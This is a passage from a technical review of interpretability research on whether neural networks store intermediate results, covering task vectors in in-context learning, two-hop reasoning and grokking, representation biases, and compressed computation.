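The result for 46 suggests that the amount the steps erase matters, not whether the modulus is prime. A number modulo 46 is equivalent to its remainders modulo 2 and 23. Multiplying by any even number erases the first remainder, but only multiplying by 23 erases the second. The network therefore has to keep most of the state through the whole chain, as it does with a prime modulus.

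Liang and Pan tested this explanation without multiplication by having networks follow a state through a sequence of lookup tables. There were 50 states and eight fixed tables, and they varied the share of tables that never merged two states. In five-step problems, all the intermediate states appeared when every table merged some states, mainly the late ones appeared with a mixture of tables, and none appeared when no table merged any. The number of steps was always the same, so chain length alone doesn't determine which results appear.

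Intermediate results became harder to find as the task required the network to preserve more information, the opposite of what a simple economic rule would predict. But the rule assumes that the network can solve the task, and the accuracies for prime moduli show that a missing result may mean only that the network couldn't sustain the computation.

The late states also depended on the training signal. When Liang and Pan removed the part of the loss that matches the student's activations to the teacher's, the late states still appeared in 31-step problems. When they also stopped training the network to write out the states, the late states disappeared. Since the student and teacher share all their weights, learning to write out the states probably made them available to the student, much as circuit sharing makes a feature appear at positions that don't need it.

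Transformers trained without either mode gave mixed results. In a three-layer network solving five-step problems, each state could be decoded at the next input position, although the loss covered only final answers. A five-layer network showed little trace of the states. The three-layer network had too few layers to compute the five steps one per layer, but it could have combined stretches of inputs, as in the doubling scheme. The five-layer network may have found a more direct way to compute the answer, or it may have represented the states in a form that the decoding method missed. We can't tell which explanations are right without intervening on both networks.

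### Easy features that the output requires

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) found that features that were easy to compute were usually strong in the networks' activations. We might expect them to be faint if networks skipped whatever was easy to compute.

In the basic experiment, a four-layer network received 32 bits and had to report two things about them. The easy feature was the value of one bit. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other bits was odd:

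$$f_{\text{easy}} = A, \qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2$$

The network learned both perfectly, including on new inputs. The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explained. They did this by predicting the activations from the feature, the reverse of what a probe does:

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert W f(I_i) - \phi(I_i)\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert \phi(I_i)\rVert^2}$$

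Here φ(I) is the vector of activations on input I, with the average subtracted, and W is the best linear prediction from the feature. The figures in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up aimed at neuroscientists, show that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%.

A feature can explain little of the variance in the activations and still completely determine an output. Suppose one neuron is 3 or −3 depending on the easy feature, and another is 1 or −1 depending on the hard one. The easy feature explains 90% of the variance, but the output layer can recover both features without error by giving the second neuron a larger weight.

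Lampinen and colleagues tested this in the 2024 paper by taking the difference between the activations predicted for the two values of a feature and adding multiples of it to the last hidden layer. They could reverse the network's answer about either feature on every test input without changing its answer about the other, except when they made extremely large changes along the hard feature. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change to the activations, as its smaller share of the variance would suggest. The network used both features, so the tenfold difference in variance is not evidence of which one mattered more to the answers.

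Part of the difference comes from the order of learning. The easy feature could be read from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy even before training, and the network learned to output it almost at once. Its share of the variance then kept growing, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Frequency also matters, as features present in 10% of examples generally explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half.

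The other part of the explanation is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, which leave different patterns in the activations. To account for all of these patterns, Lampinen and colleagues gave each possible combination of the relevant bits its own label and predicted the activations from those labels. The four-bit feature has 16 combinations, and any function of the four bits is a weighted sum of their labels. With this wider measure, the gap disappeared if the network had learned the hard feature first but remained large if it had learned both features together.

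The bias isn't universal. With dropout and the Adam optimiser, fully trained networks could represent the hard feature slightly more strongly than the easy one. Image networks with connections that skip layers represented shape more strongly than colour in pictures of single objects, though colour was easier to learn. In transformers that read strings of brackets, the encoder (the part that processes the input) most strongly represented the brackets' nesting depth, while the layer just before the answer represented a simpler feature more strongly.

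These experiments contradict the rule that easily computed features leave little trace, but they don't directly test the economic hypothesis, because the network had to output the easy bit. It had no route around its hidden layers, so every layer had to carry that bit in some form. In hierarchical equality, a = b is only an intermediate step, and the mixed solution shows that a network can solve the task without it.

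The wider measure gives a rough comparison of the two cases within one network. To compute the hard feature, a network might first work out whether W + X is odd, or count how many of the four bits are 1. Both results depend only on the four bits, so the 16 labels would capture them. When the network learned both features together, the 16 labels still explained much less variance than the single bit it had to report. The network may have dropped any such steps after using them, or it may have represented them weakly from the start. To isolate the effect of requiring a result, an experimenter could train two networks on hierarchical equality, make one of them also report whether a = b, and use DAS to see how many layers that result persists through in each.

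## Rules inferred from examples

In some tasks, the network has to infer a rule from a few input-output pairs and apply it to a new input. This is called *in-context learning* because the network learns the current rule only from its input, while its weights stay fixed. The rule is an intermediate result that seems worth storing, since it applies to every later input, but a network can also succeed without representing it at all.

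### Two ways to use the examples

Suppose every output is y = wx, where w changes from one set of examples to the next. The network sees the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), and the new input is 5. It could compress the examples into a single number,

$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2} = \frac{3 + 12}{1 + 4} = 3$$

and then multiply 3 by 5 to get 15. Once it has the 3, it no longer needs the examples.

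Alternatively, it could compare the new input x\* with the input of each example and average the example outputs, giving more weight to the closer ones:

$$\hat y = \frac{\sum_i K(x_i, x^*)\, y_i}{\sum_i K(x_i, x^*)}$$

Here K measures similarity. A new input of 1.5 is equally close to both examples, so the method correctly predicts 4.5, the average of 3 and 6. For a new input of 5, the method fails because no average of 3 and 6 can exceed 6. Attention computes weighted averages of this kind, so transformers are well suited to comparison.

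We can't conclude from a correct answer at 5 that the network stores w, because there are other ways to compare. The network could weight each output by the product of the two inputs and divide by the same 1 + 4 as before:

$$\hat y = \frac{(5\cdot 1)\cdot 3 + (5\cdot 2)\cdot 6}{1 + 4} = 15$$

This calculation is the same as the first, except that the multiplication by 5 happens inside the sum, so the value w = 3 is never computed. An interchange intervention can distinguish the two calculations. We take the activity from a run on (1, 4) and (2, 8), where w is 4, and insert it at the site that supposedly holds w, leaving the original examples in place. A network that reads a stored w should now answer 20, while one that computes the answer directly from the examples should still answer 15.

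### Task vectors in language models

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether language models compress their examples. A typical prompt is "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", to which the model should answer "Yellow". Their method has three steps:

1. Replace "Corn" with an unrelated query, "Plum", run the model, and record the activity at the last arrow after layer L. This is the *task vector*. It can't contain the colour of corn, because the model hasn't seen the word.
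2. Run the model on "Corn →" without any examples, and overwrite the arrow's activity at layer L with the task vector.
3. Compare the accuracy with that of ordinary runs with examples, and of runs with neither examples nor vector.

L was chosen by trying different layers on separate data. Across 18 simple tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, the vector preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy the models had with examples. With neither, accuracy was 10–20%.

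In these runs the model had only the vector to work from, so Hendel and colleagues also gave a model examples of one task and inserted the vector for another. When the examples asked for the next letter and the vector was for capitalising, the model capitalised 77% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector 78% and 95% of the time. This is good evidence that the later layers normally use the vector, since the model could still have used the examples. But the vector sits at the last arrow, right before the answer. The model keeps the rule from one layer to the next at that position, and it might still derive the rule again from the examples for a second query.

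*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) suggests that models assemble the rule only at certain points. Throughout the context, probes could identify which of 14 tasks applied, but activity that let a model do the task without examples formed only at certain tokens.

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, dispute the idea that one vector holds the rule. In a Llama model with three billion parameters, a probe at the last token of the examples identified the task perfectly. But replacing the activity there with activity from another task never made the model switch tasks, at any of its 28 layers. Replacing the activity at all the example outputs at once, at layer 8, switched the task in 94% of trials for one pair of tasks, but the average over all 56 ordered pairs was 16.7%. Most of the successes involved tasks with similar output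 formats. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the model stores output-format templates, spread over the examples, rather than an abstract rule.

Their failed swaps don't contradict the earlier result, because they report single-position swaps at the last example token and the first query token, whereas Hendel and colleagues used the last token before the answer. The successful swap fits more than one explanation. If a model compares the query with the examples directly, replacing the activity at all the example outputs should change its answer too.

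Even a task vector that produces the right answer may not reproduce the full effect of the examples. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) criticises earlier work for scoring vectors only by accuracy, and proposes comparing the full distribution of predictions under the vector with the distribution under the examples. Suppose the examples give "Yellow" a probability of 0.6 and "Green" 0.3, while the vector gives "Yellow" 0.3 and spreads the rest over unrelated words. Both count as correct if "Yellow" is the most likely word in each, but the vector has captured only part of what the model inferred from the examples.

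Transplants can also show which parts of a model use the rule. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) built a *function vector*, which is similar to a task vector, by summing the average outputs of 29 attention heads in Gemma 2 2B. The rules were the patterns ABA and ABB. Adding the vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB, while random vectors of the same size gave 0.5%. With nine later heads switched off, adding the vector gave only 13% on ABA and 29% on ABB, so the model needs those heads to turn the rule into an answer. The experiment multiplied the vector by 25 before adding it, so it shows what the model can do with a strong signal, and ordinary examples may work less directly.

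### Small transformers trained from scratch

The training data of pretrained models already contains many of these tasks, so Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from random weights in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. In the main task, each input x is a list of six numbers and the output is a weighted sum of them, with new weights w for every prompt. The basic network had three layers, and its prompts began with a placeholder token and contained up to 63 examples. To test for a task vector, the researchers copied the activity at an example's output into the placeholder's position in a prompt with a new input but no examples.

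The mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions. The vector was therefore informative, though it did slightly worse than the examples. Some of that information may be coarse, because the training weights clustered around six prototypes.

The vector's location suggests that the network stores the rule. The loss covers only predictions at the x positions, so the network isn't trained to predict anything at an example's output. A rule found there can't be a by-product of a prediction at that position. In one second-layer head, each x also attended mainly to the output just before it, and each output attended to itself and the previous output. We would expect this pattern if the network updated a stored rule after each example and read it at the next input.

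The main weakness is that Yang and colleagues used 50 prompts with the same w to extract each vector. With a single prompt, the transplant did no better than random. Using more prompts presumably averages out information about the particular examples in the activity, but in an ordinary run the network has only one prompt. It may get the rule from a direction that a transplant of the whole vector doesn't isolate, or it may use the examples as well. A better test would swap the activity at an output while leaving the examples in place, and researchers could use DAS to search for the right direction.

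Several changes to the network or the task affected how well the transplant worked:

| Change | Effect on the task vector |
|---|---|
| An arrow token between x and y | No better than random |
| More layers | Weaker, with the rule apparently spread over several layers |
| More numbers in each input | Strongest with four to seven, nearly absent with nine |
| More examples | Often clearest around the fourth, then fades |
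| Activations with 256 dimensions instead of 64 | Weaker for regression, stronger for a task on discrete tokens |
| Attention limited to the last few tokens | Stronger and more stable, with slightly worse predictions |

When each input contains several numbers, the division in the formula for w becomes a matrix inversion, so the rule takes more computation to derive as inputs get longer. Under the economic hypothesis, we would expect networks to store the rule more often in this case, but the vectors almost disappeared. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because a longer w also takes up more of the same 64 dimensions and needs more examples to determine. The network may have stored it in a form that the transplant missed.

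Yang and colleagues suggest that the larger regression networks can approximate the best-fitting answer directly in one pass, so they rely less on a stored rule. In the discrete task, which has only nine rules of the form y = ax + b modulo 1,000, the extra dimensions seem instead to have made room for a clearer representation of the rule.

Limiting attention comes closest to making recomputation harder, because a position can no longer reread old examples. With five layers and a window of three tokens, a prediction can depend on at most the last five examples. The stored rule did become more stable under this limit. But the network with full attention also encoded the rule well after a few examples, and lost the encoding only later. A network with a short window can only ever use the last few examples, so the added stability may have nothing to do with the difficulty of rereading.

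### Training the network to store the rule

Yang and colleagues also added a term to the loss that rewards a usable task vector:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[\ell\big(\hat y_{i+1}\text{ from examples }1,\dots,i\big) + \ell\big(\hat y_{\text{test}}\text{ from }\tau_i\text{ alone}\big)\Big]$$

Here τᵢ is the activity at the output of example i, at a layer chosen in advance. Training inserts τᵢ into a prompt without examples and penalises prediction errors on a new input. This trains the stored rule directly, whereas ordinary training affects it only through later predictions.

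In eight-layer networks, vectors from ordinary training were almost useless when transplanted. With the added loss, transplanted vectors worked nearly as well as giving the network examples, as long as the chosen layer wasn't too early. But the added loss hardly changed accuracy with examples on the three main tasks, so the ordinary networks had been solving these tasks about as well without a rule that could be extracted from one place.

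The added loss helped more when the prompts differed from those in training. The largest gain came on the discrete task when the rule changed partway through the examples. Networks trained on sequences from random grammars also handled wrong labels better. But a network trained on weighted sums did worse when Yang and colleagues scaled up the weights. The added loss also gives the network extra training in predicting from little information, so the gains may not all come from storing the rule in one vector.

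### Forcing the rule through a bottleneck

Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, changed the architecture instead of the loss. In their design, one transformer converts the examples into a vector of fixed size, called a *bottleneck*. A second network receives only this vector and the new input. It can't compare the new input with the examples, so all its information about the rule has to come through the vector. The researchers compared this design with a standard transformer of similar size that could attend to all the examples and the new input.

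The tasks included several kinds of regression and classification, pattern puzzles from IQ tests, data from experiments that switch off genes, and a game called Alchemy, in which potions change the properties of stones. In most cases a linear probe could read the true rule from the bottleneck, and much more accurately than from the raw examples, so the network had already done some of the inference.

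They then used DAS on Alchemy, where the rule has three separate parts. The intervention took ten dimensions from a run in which one part of the rule was different, and checked whether the answers changed to match the new combination. Because changing a part of the rule sometimes leaves the answer the same, they corrected the accuracy for the share B of predictions that would have been right without any intervention:

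$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{IIA} - B}{1 - B}$$

For example, an IIA of 70% and a B of 40% would give a score of 50%. The swaps worked in the bottleneck but not in the standard transformer. The bottleneck result shows that the second network uses the parts of the rule as it should. The failure in the standard transformer is much less informative, because each search covered only a ten-dimensional subspace at one location, and the rule could have been spread over several layers and positions.

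The bottleneck network did no better than the standard transformer on unfamiliar inputs, although it should have if comparison with the examples is a fragile shortcut. Both designs did well on inputs like those in training. When Mittal and colleagues drew inputs for the regression tasks from a distribution three times as wide, both did much worse, with the standard transformer slightly ahead. On new combinations of familiar rule parts, both did fairly well and about equally.

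The problem was mostly in the second network. In the example with y = wx, the bottleneck might correctly contain 3, but the second network still has to multiply it by x. If it has only learned to approximate multiplication for small inputs, it can give a wrong answer for a large one. When Mittal and colleagues replaced the second network with the true formula, performance on unfamiliar inputs improved greatly. Training the bottleneck directly to contain the true rule made almost no difference, probably because it already contained that rule. This fits Yang and colleagues' poor result with scaled weights, since a clear rule doesn't help much if the network can't apply it outside the range it was trained on.

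Nonlinear regression was an exception. The rule was itself a small neural network with 64 hidden neurons, and even the true formula gave poor results. Mittal and colleagues suspect that the rule's weights were too hard to infer from the examples. Deriving the rule takes so much work that a network does better to skip it and predict from the examples, which is the opposite of what simple economic reasoning would suggest.

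### Composing functions by position

A network can also apply a rule piece by piece, without assembling the whole rule. *Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) studies a compact transformer that learns new symbols from definitions in its input. In a typical problem, A means red, B means blue, D means pink, and "B S D" gives "pink blue pink". The network has to work out "A S B". S stands for a function that rearranges and repeats its arguments, and the function changes from problem to problem.

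The transformer has an encoder, which reads the whole problem, and a decoder, which writes the answer one colour at a time. Each has two layers. The network was right on 94% of new problems. By ablating attention heads and tracing their effects, Tang and colleagues found that it matches positions:

| Colour in the definition | Symbol it came from | Position in "B S D" | Symbol there in "A S B" | Output |
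|---|---|---|---|---|
| pink | D | third | B | blue |
| blue | B | first | A | red |
| pink | D | third | B | blue |

The encoder labels each colour in the definition with the positions of its symbol and of the function symbol. A decoder head appears to compare these positions to determine whether the symbol came first or third. Other encoder heads label red and blue with the positions of A and B in the question. For each output, the decoder goes to the next colour in the definition, gets its symbol's position, and looks for the colour in the question labelled with the same position.

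To test this account, Tang and colleagues swapped the position labels of the question's symbols at one encoder head and left the path from the definition unchanged. The head that chooses the output then attended to the other colour, as predicted, while random shuffles had no such systematic effect. Accuracy fell only to 76% because other heads do similar work, so the circuit only partly controls the answers.

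Linear probes for the identity of the function did no better than chance anywhere in the network. This fits the circuit, in which no single vector has to combine the parts of the definition. But the network does store those parts in position labels, which the encoder computes once and the decoder reads as it writes the answer. The architecture requires some storage of this kind, because the decoder receives the problem only through the encoder's output.

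A larger version with three layers in each half handled functions of up to five arguments and developed a similar circuit. But accuracy dropped to chance when Tang and colleagues moved the function symbol from the middle to the front, writing "S A B" instead of "A S B". The network had learned a procedure for one format of definition rather than a general concept of a function.

### Familiar rules and new rules

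When the rules come from a fixed set, a network can recognise which one is in force instead of working it out from nothing. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on tasks such as predicting the rolls of a biased die. They describe the activations at position t as

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

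Here μ is the average activation at that position, θₖ is the task vector for die k, and ν represents the latest roll. The weights β approximate the probability of each die given the rolls so far. Suppose one die shows a six half of the time, another shows it a sixth of the time, and both are equally likely at first. After a single six, the probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4, so the network should blend the two task vectors in those proportions. As evidence accumulates, the blend approaches a single task vector.

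A die that wasn't in the training set has no such vector. The networks could often still make good predictions for it, and their activations then lay mostly outside the directions of the task vectors. Yan and colleagues attribute this to statistics of the context, such as how often each number has come up. A network can therefore store a summary of the examples that works for a new rule without matching that rule to a familiar one. Whether it learns to do this depends partly on how varied the training tasks are, which the next section covers.

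The formula describes what the activations contain, and *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) tested whether a transformer uses such a vector. Each rule was a table giving the probability of each next state from the current one. The test inserted the second attention layer's output on one sequence into a run on another. Suppose state 1 usually leads to 2 in the first sequence and to 3 in the second, and the second sequence is now in state 1. If the later steps get the rule only from the inserted vector, the network should predict 2. The predictions matched this account, so a transformer can rely on a compressed rule even when it can attend to all the examples.

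Networks don't need an explicit rule to succeed at these tasks, though. Standard transformers did as well as networks with a bottleneck, and eight-layer networks solved regression without a rule that could be transplanted from a single site. These networks may still have held the rule in a more scattered form, since neither study intervened on many positions and layers together. An explicit rule is strictly necessary only when the architecture cuts the new input off from the examples. The network then has to store something, however easy the rule is to infer.

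## How repetition, shared use and limited capacity change what is stored

An architecture can force a network to store a result, as the bottleneck did with inferred rules. Storage can also depend on how long training lasts, how often facts occur in combination, how many outputs need the same variable, how many neurons are available, and whether the loss rewards storage directly.

### Two-step questions and long training

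In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on made-up facts about 2,000 entities. Each fact links two entities, like "Barack, wife, Michelle" or "Michelle, born in, 1964". Some training questions combined two facts, so that "Barack, wife, born in" should give 1964. Michelle, the *bridge entity*, is the intermediate result. A network can find Michelle and then look up her birth year, or it can memorise the answer to the whole question.

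Every fact appeared in training as a one-step question. Most facts (95%, the *practised* facts) also appeared in two-step questions, but the other 5% (the *isolated* facts) did not. After about 14,000 steps, the network had learned nearly all its training questions but had never answered more than 9.2% of new two-step questions about practised facts correctly. Continuing training for about 50 times as long brought this close to 100%. This late change from memorising answers to generalising is called *grokking*.

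To see what changed, Wang and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of interchange intervention. They ran the network on a two-step question, replaced the activity at the first relation ("wife") with activity from a run with a different relation, and counted how often the answer changed. Swaps at layer 5 had very little effect at the start of grokking but a large effect by the end. They also applied the network's output weights to the layer-5 activity, a method called the *logit lens*, and found that the bridge entity was prominent there throughout.

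So the network represented the bridge entity long before its answers depended on it. Because attention is causal, the network can use only "Barack, wife" when it processes the word "wife". The one-step question gives it the same input and requires the answer "Michelle", so the circuit that answers that question also produces the bridge entity here. Long training adds the second step, which uses the bridge entity.

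The tracing counted any change in the answer, right or wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, ran a more specific test on the same kind of network. They replaced the layer-5 activity for the bridge with activity from a different one-step question whose answer is the same bridge, such as "Malia, mother" for Michelle. They also replaced the second relation's activity with activity from a two-step question that had a different answer, in case the original answer was already stored there. Early in training, the network usually lost the right answer after these replacements. Later it still answered correctly, and this improvement coincided with the rise in accuracy on new questions. Adding noise at the same place lowered performance, so the network wasn't ignoring that position. By the end of training, the activity carried the identity of the bridge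 in a form that didn't depend on the question it came from.

### The ratio of two-step questions to facts

Wang and colleagues next varied φ, the number of two-step training questions per practised fact, while keeping the entities, facts and architecture the same. The network generalised faster as φ increased. At φ = 18, it reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions before it had finished learning the training set.

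Their explanation is about how many facts the weights have to hold. A network that memorises needs every fact and every two-step answer. A network that uses the bridge needs every fact once in its lower layers, for the first step, and a second copy of the practised facts in its upper layers, for the second step:

$$N_{\text{memorise}} = 40{,}000 + 38{,}000\,\varphi, \qquad N_{\text{bridge}} \le 40{,}000 + 38{,}000$$

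| φ | Items to memorise | Items needed with the bridge, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 176,800 | 78,000 |
| 7.2 | 313,600 | 78,000 |
| 18 | 724,000 | 78,000 |

Adding entities at the same φ would increase both counts by the same factor. Consistent with this, adding entities in Wang and colleagues' experiments did not change the lag between training and generalisation, measured in passes through the data.

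The count matters only if something in training favours smaller solutions. *Weight decay* does this by shrinking every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if the loss keeps pushing it back up. With φ fixed at 9, networks generalised sooner under stronger weight decay and later under weaker, as the explanation predicts. However, these runs measured only accuracy, and a count of facts only roughly measures circuit size.

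If the explanation is right, the network begins to use an intermediate result because its weights have limited room for memorised answers. Looking up a memorised answer takes one step, and going through Michelle takes two. The network therefore does more computation on each question but stores less in its weights, which is the reverse of storing a result to save computation.

### A second copy of the same facts

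Even after two million training steps, the network never learned to combine isolated facts, which appear only in one-step questions. Wang and colleagues found the bridge at layer 5 for two-step questions about these facts too, so the problem was in the second step. That step happens in the upper layers, which can't use facts stored in the lower ones and need their own copy. One-step questions don't require this second copy, so training on them alone didn't lead the network to store one.

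Zhang and colleagues separated the two steps, and compared ordinary networks with *looped* ones, which run the same four layers twice:

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Near-perfect | 1.00 |
| Isolated | Practised | Improves late in training | 0.97 |
| Practised | Isolated | Fails | 0.97 |
| Isolated | Isolated | Fails | 0.84 |

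In a looped network, the second step uses the same weights as the first, so one copy of each fact is enough. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that a similar design could learn to combine isolated facts, though slowly. Zhang and colleagues also repaired ordinary networks by training only the upper layers on isolated facts, using activations as input instead of words. Both repairs are stronger evidence for the explanation than a probe could be, because they change the supposed cause and the failure largely goes away.

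The result in the second row is less settled. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) found no generalisation when training systematically excluded any component of either step from two-step questions. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, models succeeded with isolated first facts later than with practised ones, so differences in training length might explain the disagreement.

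Wang and colleagues also trained networks to compare two entities, for example by age. This task avoids the problem because neither lookup depends on the other. The network looks up both ages in its lower layers and compares them in its upper ones, so it needs only one copy of the facts. On this task, the ordinary transformer did generalise to isolated facts.

Even with shared layers, the data mix affects whether a bridge appears at all. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, kept the facts fixed and added two-step training questions that contained the isolated facts:

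| Added questions | Accuracy on pairs of isolated facts | Bridge visible in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | High, but takes about a million steps | Yes |
| Isolated facts in both places | High within 300,000 steps | Yes |
| Isolated facts only in second place | High eventually | No |

The network in the last row appears from the outside to have grokked the task, but it couldn't combine new facts the researchers taught it with old ones. The networks with a visible bridge could use a new fact in the first step almost immediately, but not in the second.

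He and colleagues also argue that networks follow the same path for practised facts before and after grokking. Their evidence comes from the logit lens, which shows that the bridge is present but not that the network uses it. Wang and colleagues also saw the bridge before grokking, but their swaps at that stage had little effect. In the last row, the lens could have missed a bridge in an unfamiliar form, although the poor transfer to new facts makes a real difference more likely.

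### Training on written steps

Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, kept the architecture and the facts the same and varied whether a network had to write out its intermediate results before answering. They trained 12-layer transformers on several tasks and tested them on entities that had appeared in no multi-step training question:

| Task | Answer only | With written steps | Written steps that were right |
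|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Largest or smallest of three | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Sort three | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Sort four | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Find the entity that meets two conditions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.93 |

Once the network has written "Michelle", the second step starts again at the first layer, where all the facts are, so the network doesn't need a second copy of them. It generalised within 3,000 training steps. Writing down an intermediate result isn't enough if the network hasn't learned the step that uses it. In the last task, the network wrote mostly correct lists of the entities that met each condition, but then failed to find the one on both lists.

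To compare learning speeds, Pengmei and colleagues fitted accuracy after t training steps with

$$\text{Acc}(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k\,(\log_{10} t - \log_{10} t_0)}}$$

where L is the final accuracy, t₀ the step at which accuracy reaches half of L, and k the steepness. For finding the largest of three values, with relatively few multi-step examples, t₀ was about 16,000 with written steps and 120,000 without, and L was 0.94 against 0.60.

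Midway through training on comparison and sorting, the networks often gave the right answer after a wrong written step. Pengmei and colleagues take this as a sign of a shortcut that bypasses the steps. But some of these answers could still depend on the written steps. If the heights are 65, 72 and 68 and the network writes 64, 72 and 68, it can still pick the tallest person from the numbers it wrote. The gap in accuracy between steps and answers can't distinguish the two cases, but changing a written value and checking whether the answer changes would.

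*Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (Yao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used the logit lens and causal tracing to examine networks trained on Wang and colleagues' two-step task. For practised facts, the bridge appeared at layer 3 in networks trained with written steps and at layer 5 in those trained without them. A simpler explanation than the one Yao and colleagues offer is that training with written steps directly rewards the network for outputting the bridge. They suggest that the earlier appearance leaves more layers for the second step, but that step runs in a new pass after the network has written the bridge, so it has all the layers anyway.

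### One variable, several outputs

In the two-step task, each new question about Michelle gives the network another use for the same bridge. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, varied the number of uses directly. Their inputs were non-linear mixtures of a few underlying variables, and each task was a yes-or-no question about a weighted sum of those variables. For example, if the variables were size and brightness, one task could be to decide whether size is above 3, and another whether size plus brightness is above 5.

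For a single task, the network only has to determine which side of one boundary the input falls on. With fifty such tasks, it could learn fifty separate boundaries, or it could recover size and brightness and solve each task with its own weighted sum of the two. As the number of tasks grew, the hidden layer came to represent the underlying variables in a form that weighted sums could use, although the network was never trained to output them. A classifier for one variable, trained on part of the range of the others, then also worked on the rest of that range.

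That evidence comes from decoders, not from interventions on the variables. The tasks were also all simple functions of the same few variables, so we can't infer from the result what happens when tasks have less in common.

In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) give a reason why training favours shared variables. They analyse networks whose neurons only compute weighted sums, with switches that determine which pathways are active on each input. Pathways compete to reduce the error, and those that serve more input-output combinations learn faster.

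A small case shows where the speed comes from. Suppose K outputs should all equal some quantity q, which varies with variance 1. One hidden neuron receives q with weight w and passes it to every output with weight v. Gradient descent then changes the weights at the rates

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = K v\,(1 - vw), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = w\,(1 - vw)$$

While both weights are small, they grow roughly like $e^{\sqrt{K}\,t}$, where K is the number of outputs sharing the neuron, because w receives an error signal from every output. If each output had a separate neuron for q, K would be 1 and the weights would grow like $e^{t}$. With four outputs, the shared neuron's weights grow to a useful size in about half the time, and by then little error remains to train the separate neurons.

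This argument doesn't depend on how hard q is to compute. In the earlier adder with outputs a + b + c and a + b − c, a stored a + b would grow about 1.4 times as fast as two separate copies, even though one neuron can compute the sum at any time. Networks may therefore store easy results because several outputs need them, which the economic hypothesis doesn't predict. But this result comes from mathematics and simulations of simplified networks, and someone would have to test it with swaps in ordinary ones.

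### The same function learned more than once

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, found much less sharing than we might expect from this theory. They froze a trained network's weights and learned a mask that removed as many of them as possible while preserving the network's ability to do one part of the task. Comparing the masks for two parts shows how many weights both parts use.

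In one task, a network had to add two separate pairs of numbers. For each pair, a mask removed some weights and kept a set that was enough to do the addition. The two sets overlapped surprisingly little, so the network had apparently learned addition twice. This is stronger evidence than finding two similar representations, because removing weights is an intervention. However, other weights might also have been enough, and the method doesn't test any intermediate value.

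The finding is compatible with the race between pathways because the two studies concern different kinds of sharing. If two outputs need a + b, one neuron can serve both. But to share the work of computing two different sums, a + b and c + d, the network would have to bring both pairs to the same weights, either one after the other or in a common format. The loss does not reward that extra routing. The ordinary transformers in the two-step task had the same difficulty and learned the lookup of practised facts separately in the lower and upper layers, whereas the looped transformers had to use the same weights for both lookups.

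### Too few neurons

Limiting a network's neurons should be the most direct way to make it compute efficiently. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) studied this with a task called Universal-AND. The network receives 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, with only three on at a time. For each of the 4,950 pairs of inputs, it must output whether both are on. Newgas varied the number of hidden neurons from 20 to 10,000 but did not limit the output layer's weights, so only neurons were scarce.

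One might expect a network with few neurons to give them to some pairs and drop the others. Instead, nearly every neuron read all the inputs, using just two weights, typically about 0.1 and −0.25, scattered at random. For any particular pair v₁ and v₂, this divides the neurons into four groups. With a constant of 0.05 added before negative values become zero, and all other inputs off, the groups respond like this:

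| Group, with its weights for v₁ and v₂ | Both off | Only v₁ on | Only v₂ on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B₁: 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂: −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C: −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output: 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the right answer. For a different pair the same neurons fall into different groups, and the output layer combines them differently. When a third input is on, it disturbs every neuron, but the output layer averages over many neurons in each group, so much of the disturbance cancels. Newgas estimates the remaining error as

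$$\text{variance} \propto \frac{s^2}{d}$$

for s active inputs and d neurons. Halving the number of neurons doubles the variance, and the design stays the same.

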